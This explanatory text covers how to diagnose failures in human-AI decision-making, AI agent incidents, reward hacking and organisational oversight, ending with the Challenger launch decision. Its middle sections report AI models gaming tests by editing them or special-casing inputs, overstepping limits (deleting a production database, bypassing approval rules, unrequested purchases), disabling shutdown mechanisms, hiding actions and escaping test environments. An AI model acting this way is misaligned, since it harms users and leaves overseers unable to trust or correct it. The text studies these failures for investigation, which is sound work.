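In the simplified example, the person and the aid disagree in 26 cases, and the person follows the aid in 21.2 of them, a reliance level of 82%. If the available information reveals who is right in every disagreement, the rational level is 18 out of 26, or 69%, so the person over-relies. The best attainable score is 98, because both are wrong in two cases. Always following the aid gives an R₀ of 90, and Rₘ is 94.8. Reliance loss is therefore 0.40 and discrimination loss 0.45.

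If nothing in the cases shows which answer is right, the best policy is to follow the aid every time, because it is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. A person who follows it 82% of the time would then rely on it too little. The person's score of 91.2 shows that some useful information was available, since always following the aid scores only 90. But an investigator who does not know what information was available cannot say how much reliance was appropriate.

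Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to improve performance because they made people rely too much on the system. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of the lost score. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These people therefore needed help recognising where the AI was likely to fail, and warning them to trust it less would have achieved little.

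The same reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Discrimination loss was smaller when people were told how accurate the AI was than when the words behind its answer were highlighted, although reliance loss was similar. But the AI was so much better than the people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering the person's answer. We can therefore learn little from an experiment like this about how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's.

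### When is it rational to check less?

Someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be using their time well. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an ideal operator cannot look at everything all the time and will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would look at the readings and show that the real operator looked less often.

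The NASA experiment gives this objection some support. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to a safe value after 10 seconds if the student did not respond. To be sure of catching every event, a student had to look at the gauges at least every 10 seconds, or about 400 times over the 4,000 seconds of the experiment. A student without the aid would find 78 gauge events this way, while a student with the aid would find only four that it had not announced. Each look was about twenty times less useful to students with the aid, so it made sense for them to look less often.

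There is little sign that the students with the aid gained anything by looking at the gauges less, such as more attention for another task. They were not significantly better at following the moving target, and they reported putting in as much effort as the others, though the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

The objection is weaker for commission errors. The aid gave 94 instructions, six of them wrong, and a student could check each one by glancing at a gauge or the map. Checking 94 instructions to catch six errors takes far less effort than looking 400 times to catch four.

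At the storage site, checking a tag is worthwhile when the chance that the tag is wrong, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, exceeds the value of the time it takes. Suppose one tag in 500 hides a real overfill and looking at the graph takes a minute. The operator should check every tag if a spill would do more harm than losing 500 minutes of work, which almost any spill would. The calculation would change if other urgent alarms were waiting, because the minute would then be worth more. An investigator needs the whole night's log, not just the line for 03:10, to judge whether that was the case.

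### Loss of skill

People who use an aid for a long time may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at centres in Poland before and after those centres introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients after the AI was introduced.

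The colonoscopies compared were all done without AI, so the doctors had no output to accept and the result does not show over-reliance. It suggests that they lost some skill or became less careful when searching without help. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with or without AI. If doctors in the later period tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would fall even if nobody's ability had changed. A heavier workload could have the same effect.

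A randomised trial could separate these explanations by giving the aid to only some doctors, then testing all of them without it. If those who had used the aid did worse at first but recovered within a few sessions, they had probably changed their habits rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma.

Loss of skill can also hide over-reliance. Suppose the person in the simplified example uses the aid for a year, and their accuracy without it falls from 80% to 60%. When the aid is wrong, they are right 30% of the time, as before. An investigator who tests them without the aid now will conclude that wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points, down from 50 a year earlier. They would seem to be relying on the aid more sensibly, when in fact they had become worse at the task. Investigators therefore need a measurement from before the aid arrived, or a comparison group that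 has never used it.

### When the system acts instead of advising

People can reject wrong advice, but they may not get the chance when an AI agent, which carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, makes a mistake. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the people involved when agents fail. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, screened 950 candidates and kept 695 in which the failure arose between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted these into 12 overlapping failure modes. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed.

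All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. One mode covers failures that people could see but had no real opportunity to stop before they took effect. Of its 60 incidents, 54 involved high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have reacted in time, so it would be wrong to blame the user for poor monitoring during those seconds. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing domains but also allowed destructive changes. That token was a latent condition, and an investigator should ask who issued it and what they knew about its permissions.

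Other incidents did leave time to intervene, and one of them looks much more like complacency. A Tesla driver died when his car drove under a lorry with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system regularly for months and had posted videos praising it.

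An approval step gives people back the chance to reject a bad action, but Wang and colleagues warn that people may come to approve actions without checking them. An agent may also bypass the step, as when Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so avoided a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Huang (2026) adds in an opinion essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, that people usually approve single operations, while the harm can come from the whole sequence. If so, a log of approvals does not show that anyone accepted an obviously wrong answer, because each step may have looked reasonable. To test this, investigators could show one group of users the steps one at a time and another group the expected end result, then compare how often each group stops the agent.

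The 695 incidents can't be used to estimate how common any of these failures is, because they come from public reports, which probably over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-language news. The search also missed some relevant cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 of all 2,775 such records would belong, although all 23 fit the existing failure modes. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some of the differences between the two groups may be due to newer products or changes in what journalists report. The high-autonomy group includes both agents whose users approve a plan in advance and agents whose users see only a summary afterwards, although these users have very different chances of stopping a mistake.

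Wang and colleagues suggest a more direct test: keep the model and the task the same, and change only how much the agent can do before a person is involved. In one of their incidents, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If the agent had received the same request but had been unable to buy anything, it could only have given him a list.

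## How do machines go wrong when they optimise a measured target?

The storage-site software had already tagged the 03:10 alarm "probable sensor fault" when the operator opened it, so part of the diagnosis concerns the software alone. Developers usually build such software by machine learning: they choose a measure of success, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. The measure is nearly always a proxy, a stand-in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives common examples, such as user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code.

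Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured target without accomplishing the intended task. It is only one possible reason for a wrong answer.

### Four causes that can look alike

A system may lack the ability to do the task. If the tagging software uses rules too crude to distinguish a stuck sensor from a slowly filling tank, it will tag alarms incorrectly no matter what its developers reward it for.

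The measured target may be a misleading proxy for what a machine's designers want. Rogero recounts an early case in which a boat in a video game scored well by speeding in circles to collect power-ups, instead of finishing the race as its designers wanted.

The system may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose designers reward a game-playing agent for reaching a coin, and the coin is at the far right of every training level. The agent may learn to run right. If the designers then move the coin, the agent still jumps every obstacle but runs past the coin. Similarly, a model can learn to satisfy its grader when doing so also gives the user what they want. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the model o3 when the grader's criteria conflicted with the user's wishes. The model strongly favoured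 the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed.

Finally, the inputs may be unlike the training data. Zech and colleagues trained models to identify pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the models did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates. Rogero classes this as reward hacking, but it could equally count as the models learning the wrong rule, which the unfamiliar scans exposed. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* also warns that its categories of failure overlap.

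Even so, the four causes predict different results in their pure forms:

| Cause | Score on the proxy in training | Real performance on familiar cases | Real performance on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Low | Low | Low |
| Misleading proxy | High | Low | Low |
| Goal learned wrongly | High | High | Low, but skilful in pursuit of something else |
| Inputs unlike the training data | High | High | Low, with no consistent aim |

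### Why the best score disappoints

Choosing by score leads to some disappointment even when nothing exploits the measure. Suppose a developer tests many versions of the tagging software and gives each a score U, which is the sum of the version's true value V and an error E. V and E are independent, follow normal bell curves and centre on zero. For a version that scored u:

expected V = u × var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(E))

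Here var means variance, a measure of spread. The formula holds because the best prediction of one normal variable from another is a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Since E is independent of V, the covariance of V with the score V + E is var(V), and the variance of the score is var(V) + var(E).

If the true value V and the error E have equal variances, a version that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because V and E are then interchangeable and each makes up half of the score on average. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is only 1.

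The developer should still keep the version with the highest score, because a higher score always implies a higher expected true value, but it would be a mistake to promise customers an improvement of 4. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

The result can be much worse if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the score is exactly right except for a bug that affects one version in 1,000 and adds between 100 and 1,000 points at random. True values still follow a bell curve, with a variance of 1. A developer who tests 100 versions will probably not encounter the bug, and the top-scoring version will then have a true value of about 2.5. A developer who tests 10,000 versions will almost certainly encounter the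 bug, and the top-scoring version will be one that has it. That version's expected true value is about zero, the same as for a version picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines this problem in language models trained on rewards learned from human feedback. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from the original, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. The researchers showed that if these errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best-scoring models reach arbitrarily high true value, but if they are heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The errors they measured in some reward models were consistent with the light-tailed case, but they warn that future rewards may differ because heavy tails are common in real applications.

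In all these examples, the errors existed before anyone searched and were independent of how good each version was. Reward hacking is different because the system's own behaviour creates the error. A coding model that rewrites a test raises its score without improving its program, and may have stopped working on the program altogether. The formula no longer applies because it requires V and E to be independent. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking on long programming tasks, cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy can be hacked.

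A retest can help distinguish random error from a flaw in the test. If each test has a fresh random error, versions that scored 4 should average 2 the second time. A version that exploits a flaw in the test will score 4 again, so the developer needs a different test.

### METR's findings

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking. Some of its evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes one of the tricks METR saw, in which a model altered the timing function to fool the scoring program.

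Rogero reprints the results of an experiment in which METR varied the wording of the prompt. The model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 70% when asked not to reward hack. The rate was also 70% when the model was told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. It was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

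These figures are all multiples of five, which would fit about 20 runs per prompt. If so, the gap between 80% and 95% is three runs, which is too small to show that the last request backfired. It is safer to say that none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments, fabricating results or hiding what they had done. Rogero cites the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode,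 a programming benchmark.

The 44 incidents show that such behaviour occurs at leading companies, but estimating how often requires knowing how many tasks the agents did. The 80% figure is a rate, but it counts both successful and failed attempts at hacking and comes from an unfinished benchmark. Rogero reports that in METR's later evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Frequent cheating can therefore hide a lack of ability or make ability hard to measure.

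### Tasks that only cheating can pass

In ordinary tasks, someone has to judge whether a high score came from honest work. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by altering existing programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass. In one task, a program has to count certain whole numbers in a given range. The correct count for one test case is 2, but the altered test requires 3, so any program that passes must have violated the written specification.

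The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two ways. A one-off alteration changes a single expected answer. A conflicting alteration keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. They altered the tests for 103 short problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 larger ones from SWE-bench, which uses faults in real software projects. For SWE-bench, they discarded any task where either the known correct fix or an empty fix passed the altered tests. In the main instructions, they told models to stop and report a flawed test, and not to write code around it or change it.

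GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, counted calls to the program so they could give different answers to the same input, or redefined "equals" so that a wrong answer counted as right. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

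*ImpossibleBench* found that models cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. A later paper, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), found that models looked for leaked answers even where none could leak, mostly on the hardest tasks. These findings are compatible, although they seem to conflict. In an ordinary task, difficulty makes honest work more likely to fail, which gives a model a reason to look for another way to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work always fails, so extra difficulty only makes it harder to cheat successfully.

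The design has other limits. Zhong and colleagues tested eight models that are now at least a year old, and they did not run their validity checks on the LiveCodeBench tasks, which have no standard solutions. More importantly, in the main experiments a model that reported a task as impossible still had to continue for a fixed number of turns while receiving messages about failed tests, which may have encouraged cheating. The rates are also weak evidence about everyday use. Rogero cites a Transluce study of real coding sessions that found severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of transcripts.

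### Comparing the proxy with an independent measure

The most direct way to investigate a particular failure is to measure the intended result in a way the system did not train on. If both the proxy score and this independent score are low, the system may lack ability. If the proxy score is high but the independent score is low, the proxy is probably misleading. At the storage site, the independent measure would be the share of real overfills tagged as sensor faults.

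An independent measure can still miss the same failures as the proxy. Rogero describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, in which an AI reviewer read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A second set of tests would not have revealed this, because the copied solutions were correct. This may help explain a result that *SpecBench* cites from another benchmark, EvilGenie, where AI judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

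AI judges also miss some cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, where every pass was a known cheat, they caught 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones. One judge accepted a model's claim that it was preserving "backward compatibility" with older software, even though the task was to stop using the older settings.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants an opportunity to cheat in each of 89 programming environments, so that software can detect whether an agent used it. This works well for the planted opportunities but is less informative about flaws unknown to the designers.

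### Changing the instructions

If a model misunderstood what the user wanted, clearer instructions should help. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI incidents, describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a sentence saying that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the maths, the behaviour disappeared. The models had apparently been confused about which instruction to follow.

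Zhong and colleagues also varied their instructions, with results that depended heavily on the tasks. For GPT-5 on the conflicting versions:

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

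One loose prompt told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, instructions that conflict when the tests are wrong. That conflict cannot fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on over 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt didn't tell them to pass the tests. On SWE-bench, giving GPT-5 the option to stop reduced its cheating far more than stricter wording did, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

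Changing the wording of a task may also change the incentive. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, a participant repeated one of METR's RE-Bench tasks, which was to train a model, with o3. It reward hacked in all ten runs. Explicitly telling o3 not to copy a reference model did not help. Warning it that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced reward hacking to three runs in ten. The sample is small, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Confusion about the rule is an unlikely explanation, since a clear rule failed and a threat worked. However, the threat might also have made it clearer that copying counted as cheating.

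### Removing the incentive

To find out whether an incentive caused a model's misbehaviour, investigators can remove the incentive and keep the instructions the same. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents take harmful actions when their goals or continued operation are under threat and they have an opportunity to act. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of cases with both a threat and an opportunity, and in about 35% when the researchers removed one of them. The threat clearly made a difference, but the model must also have had some other reason, because it still misbehaved in about a third of cases without the threat.

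Removing one factor can also make a real cause look unimportant. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to make a draft fundraising email to investors more compelling. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed such concerns in the email in 65% of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content. The material therefore triggered the behaviour, but it raised ethical, legal and financial concerns together.

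Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several concerns together reduced it to about 3%. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference in the original version. But after the researchers had removed several other concerns, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%, a difference small enough to need confirmation. A researcher who tested each factor only on the original version would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

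### Rerunning from the same state

Investigators can sometimes return a model to the moment before a failure and let it act again, which they can never do with a person. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one run cannot show whether an action was typical. Repeated runs show how often the action occurs, and starting them from different points can show where the failure became likely. If a model deletes a file in 5% of runs restarted before it read a certain message, and in 80% of runs restarted just after, the message probably contributed to the deletion.

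An investigator who reruns a model only a few times can miss a shortcut that it takes occasionally. If a model takes a forbidden shortcut 13% of the time, the investigator has a 25% chance of never seeing it in ten reruns, but less than a 2% chance of never seeing it in thirty. In a recent study that tried to explain models' behaviour, Anthropic used thirty responses for each change to a prompt.

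To rerun a failure, investigators also need at least the full message history and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, an outside website that the model used may have changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that earlier work treats the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Reruns can show how often a failure follows from a given state, but not why one particular run went wrong when most did not.

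### Confusion or intent?

Model forensics uses these probes to investigate why a model took a harmful action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was violating the user's intent. The remedies differ. If a confused model deletes monitoring code, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough. A misaligned model might look for a way around the filter.

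Words such as "knew" can mislead here, because a model may not have stable, human-like motives. The essay therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many situations. It lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives a similar reason for systematically varying a model's surroundings: a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding.

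Some of the benign explanations are open to dispute. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, but it often put the answers to the practice problems in the prompt instead. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped, and they concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement. But a model that knew it was cheating might also stop when it had to report on itself. Giving the same reminder without requiring a written answer would help show which explanation is right.

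A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working, is a useful source of hypotheses, but investigators cannot assume it is accurate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined a security incident at UK AISI in which an Anthropic model wrongly stated that its targets were simulated. The investigators suspect that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because acting on them helps to complete the task, even though the error sounds like confusion. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states that it is in a simulation.

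*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, investigates six situations by reading traces for possible explanations and then testing those explanations with experiments. One situation concerns apparent laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check for a certain type of programming error to a software library, and then to save a small file to the project. The library already contained many of these errors, so the new check blocked the file. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after writing in its trace that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

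The researchers first asked whether Kimi was taking the shortcut by mistake. Its rate of taking the shortcut fell smoothly as they removed errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. Lack of ability could also explain this pattern, since a shorter list is easier to finish, but Kimi fixed every error in some runs, so it was capable of doing the work. To test whether it had misunderstood the task, the researchers asked it, in the third person, what should be done. It never recommended leaving the errors, as it sometimes should have if it believed they should stay.

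The researchers then looked for evidence that Kimi knew the user would disapprove. They let it choose between a broad review of its work, which would reveal the shortcut, and a narrow one, which would not. If Kimi were trying to hide the shortcut, it should choose the narrow review more often after taking it than after fixing all the errors. They found no such difference. They concluded that Kimi was disposed to avoid effort and that there was no substantial evidence it was knowingly defying the user.

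The researchers are cautious about the second half of that conclusion. Kimi might have recognised the choice of review as a test, failed to understand it, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal it. Suppose that a model that knew it was defying the user would still pass this test 80% of the time, and a model that did not know would always pass. If the odds that Kimi knew were even before the test, its pass would lower them only to four to five. The researchers could learn more by giving the same choice to a model trained to hide its shortcuts. If that model chose the narrow review, Kimi's result would be stronger evidence that it had nothing to hide.

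## How does oversight inside an organisation break down?

Suppose a night operator at the storage site had reported, three months before the spill, that the software sometimes tagged real alarms as sensor faults. Her supervisor had never seen this cause an overflow, so he summarised her report as "occasional wrong tags, monitoring". The site manager read that line in a list of forty items and assumed the software company was dealing with it. The company's engineers assumed operators checked the graph, as the manual required. When deliveries increased, the manager let operators leave tagged alarms unchecked until the end of a busy period. No tank overflowed that month, so the new practice began to look safe.

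Each of these people acted reasonably on what they knew, yet the warning achieved nothing. It lost detail on the way up, and the site and the software company each relied on the other to act. Pressure of work then led to a looser limit, and a month without incident looked like proof that the change was harmless. Even if three careful managers in turn each pass on 80% of the serious warnings they receive, only about half reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

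The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the part of this process in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because earlier occurrences did no harm. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### The night before the launch

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint had a primary and a backup O-ring, rubber seals that stiffen in the cold.

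The company Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each launch went through four levels of review. Thiokol certified its own work at Level IV, Marshall's project managers reviewed it at Level III, the shuttle programme manager reviewed it at Level II, and NASA headquarters held the final review at Level I.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had blown past some of them and left black soot. In a telephone conference, Thiokol recommended against launching with O-rings below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, argued that cold rings would seal too slowly, but he said he could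 not quantify the risk. Someone pointed out that soot had also appeared after a launch at 75°F.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reasoning. He later accepted that he might have mentioned having to wait until April, and said his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

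The evening before the Challenger launch, managers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, conferred in private for about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening it had tried to prove that the launch was unsafe, and could not. Thiokol then recommended launching, and when a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

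Marshall and Thiokol each treated the other as a safeguard. Hardy, at Marshall, relied on Thiokol to refuse a dangerous launch, while Marshall's objections made Lund, at Thiokol, wonder what he had missed.

The dispute never reached the people who approved the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell Level II. Mulloy called the Level II manager at about 11:30 that night, but only about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters. Mulloy testified that the O-ring question belonged at Level III because it broke no launch criterion and Level III had resolved it. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

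Warnings about the cold had failed to reach headquarters before. In February 1985, after the 53°F launch, an 18-page briefing at Marshall warned that low temperature made leaks past the O-rings more likely. By the time it reached headquarters, according to the Presidential Commission, the briefing had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart called the risk acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had stopped counting on the backup ring in its own list of critical parts in December 1982.

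### Did the managers break the rules?

Many people concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in Marshall's official history, summarises the Commission's case that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls this kind of explanation the amoral calculator model, in which decision-makers weigh costs and benefits and choose to do wrong.

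Vaughan was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and expected to find one at NASA. She chose three of the most controversial alleged rule violations to study closely. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that these actions had complied with NASA's rules, and she had to discard her hypothesis and start again (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

An outsider could misread the term "launch constraint" in the records. Mulloy testified that a constraint obliged him to present the latest evidence at each review and show that the earlier reasons for flying still held. He placed one on the shuttle in July 1985 and then waived it for six launches in a row, which could look like repeatedly overriding a ban. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls realising from one such exchange in testimony that the Commission had not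 understood the manager's language.

Vaughan then reconstructed every decision about the space shuttle's boosters from 1977 to 1985 in chronological order. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified in public. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), first published in 1996, opens with the eve of the launch and then goes back through the earlier years. It returns to that evening in the eighth chapter, after the reader has learned what the participants had come to regard as normal.

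Reading forwards in time partly protects against hindsight bias, because it also shows the reassuring tests and successful repairs that people could see at the time.

The Commission's own chronology shows how the accepted level of damage rose. The designers had expected hot gas never to touch the O-rings.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First O-ring erosion in flight, 0.053 inches deep | The next flight's reviews did not consider it |
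| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Analysts put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches; a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas passed a primary ring and heated the backup | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the backup also eroded | Managers blamed the leak test and raised its pressure |

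The April 1985 result should have cast doubt on the whole calculation. Erosion was nearly twice the calculated maximum, which assumed that the primary ring would seal. That ring was in a nozzle joint, while the failure that later destroyed *Challenger* was in a field joint, between two segments of the booster. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other. Mulloy replied that his team could explain the result, because a low-pressure leak test could miss a defective seal.

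Raising the test pressure was a precaution, but it made O-ring damage common, and common damage is easier to regard as normal. The test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes let in jets of hot gas. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with O-ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

In the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), Vaughan says that the belief in acceptable risk began in small groups of people doing the work, and that a wider "culture of production" reinforced it. Pressure to keep flying could therefore influence engineers and managers without anyone deciding to trade safety for the schedule.

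Her account convincingly explains how the limits moved, but it is less convincing if it means that the managers broke no rules. NASA's reporting rules required Marshall to tell Level II about launch constraints, and Level II apparently never heard of this one. A 1980 letter from Marshall said that a constraint should stand until staff had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not happen on the next flight, but Mulloy's reviewers expected more erosion and argued that the joint would tolerate it. Following the rules would not have made the decisions good, either. The Commission concluded that a briefing to headquarters in August 1985 was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

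The explanation matters for prevention because punishment might deter managers who gamble, but it does little to stop a limit from rising slightly after each safe flight. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. According to *System Effects*, unexpected faults were so routine on the shuttle that neither the foam nor the O-ring erosion stood out as a signal of danger. This recurrence fits Vaughan's explanation better than one that depends on a few bad managers in 1986.

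### How much did 24 safe flights prove?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because the agency lowered its standards each time it got away with a risk. NASA's 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was low. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still complete 24 flights safely about 38% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would do so about 98% of the time, which is only about 2.6 times as often. None of those 24 flights had launched with O-rings anywhere near as cold as the 31°F at *Challenger*'s final launch.

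The O-ring damage on earlier flights gave more information than the safe landings did, but the people on the telephone conference looked at only part of that information. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo course handout by Cherry, reprints the plot they discussed and the introduction to a later analysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). The plot shows the seven earlier flights with damaged or overheated O-rings in the field joints. The temperatures for those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with problems at both ends, and some participants concluded that temperature had no effect.

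The plot left out flights without damage, because people thought they had nothing to say about temperature. The Commission's flight records supply the missing column:

| Temperature of O-rings | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The middle column alone shows damage on four cold flights and three warm ones, which looks like no pattern. Using the last column as well gives a damage rate of 100% for cold flights and 16% for warm ones. (The Commission gave the warm rate as three in twenty, which includes a flight whose boosters sank.) If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest of these 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

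NASA's increase in the leak-test pressure in the field joints probably contributed to the damage, but it does not explain away the effect of cold. All four cold flights came after the increase, but so did 11 warm ones. Damage occurred on all four of the cold flights and on only two of those 11 warm flights.

Dalal and colleagues fitted a curve relating temperature to the chance of O-ring damage. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure in a field joint at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had postponed the launch until it was 60°F. The 13% estimate is much less certain than the finding that cold increased the risk of O-ring damage, because it depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. NASA rarely made such estimates at the time, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that the agency's resistance to them contributed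 to the accident.

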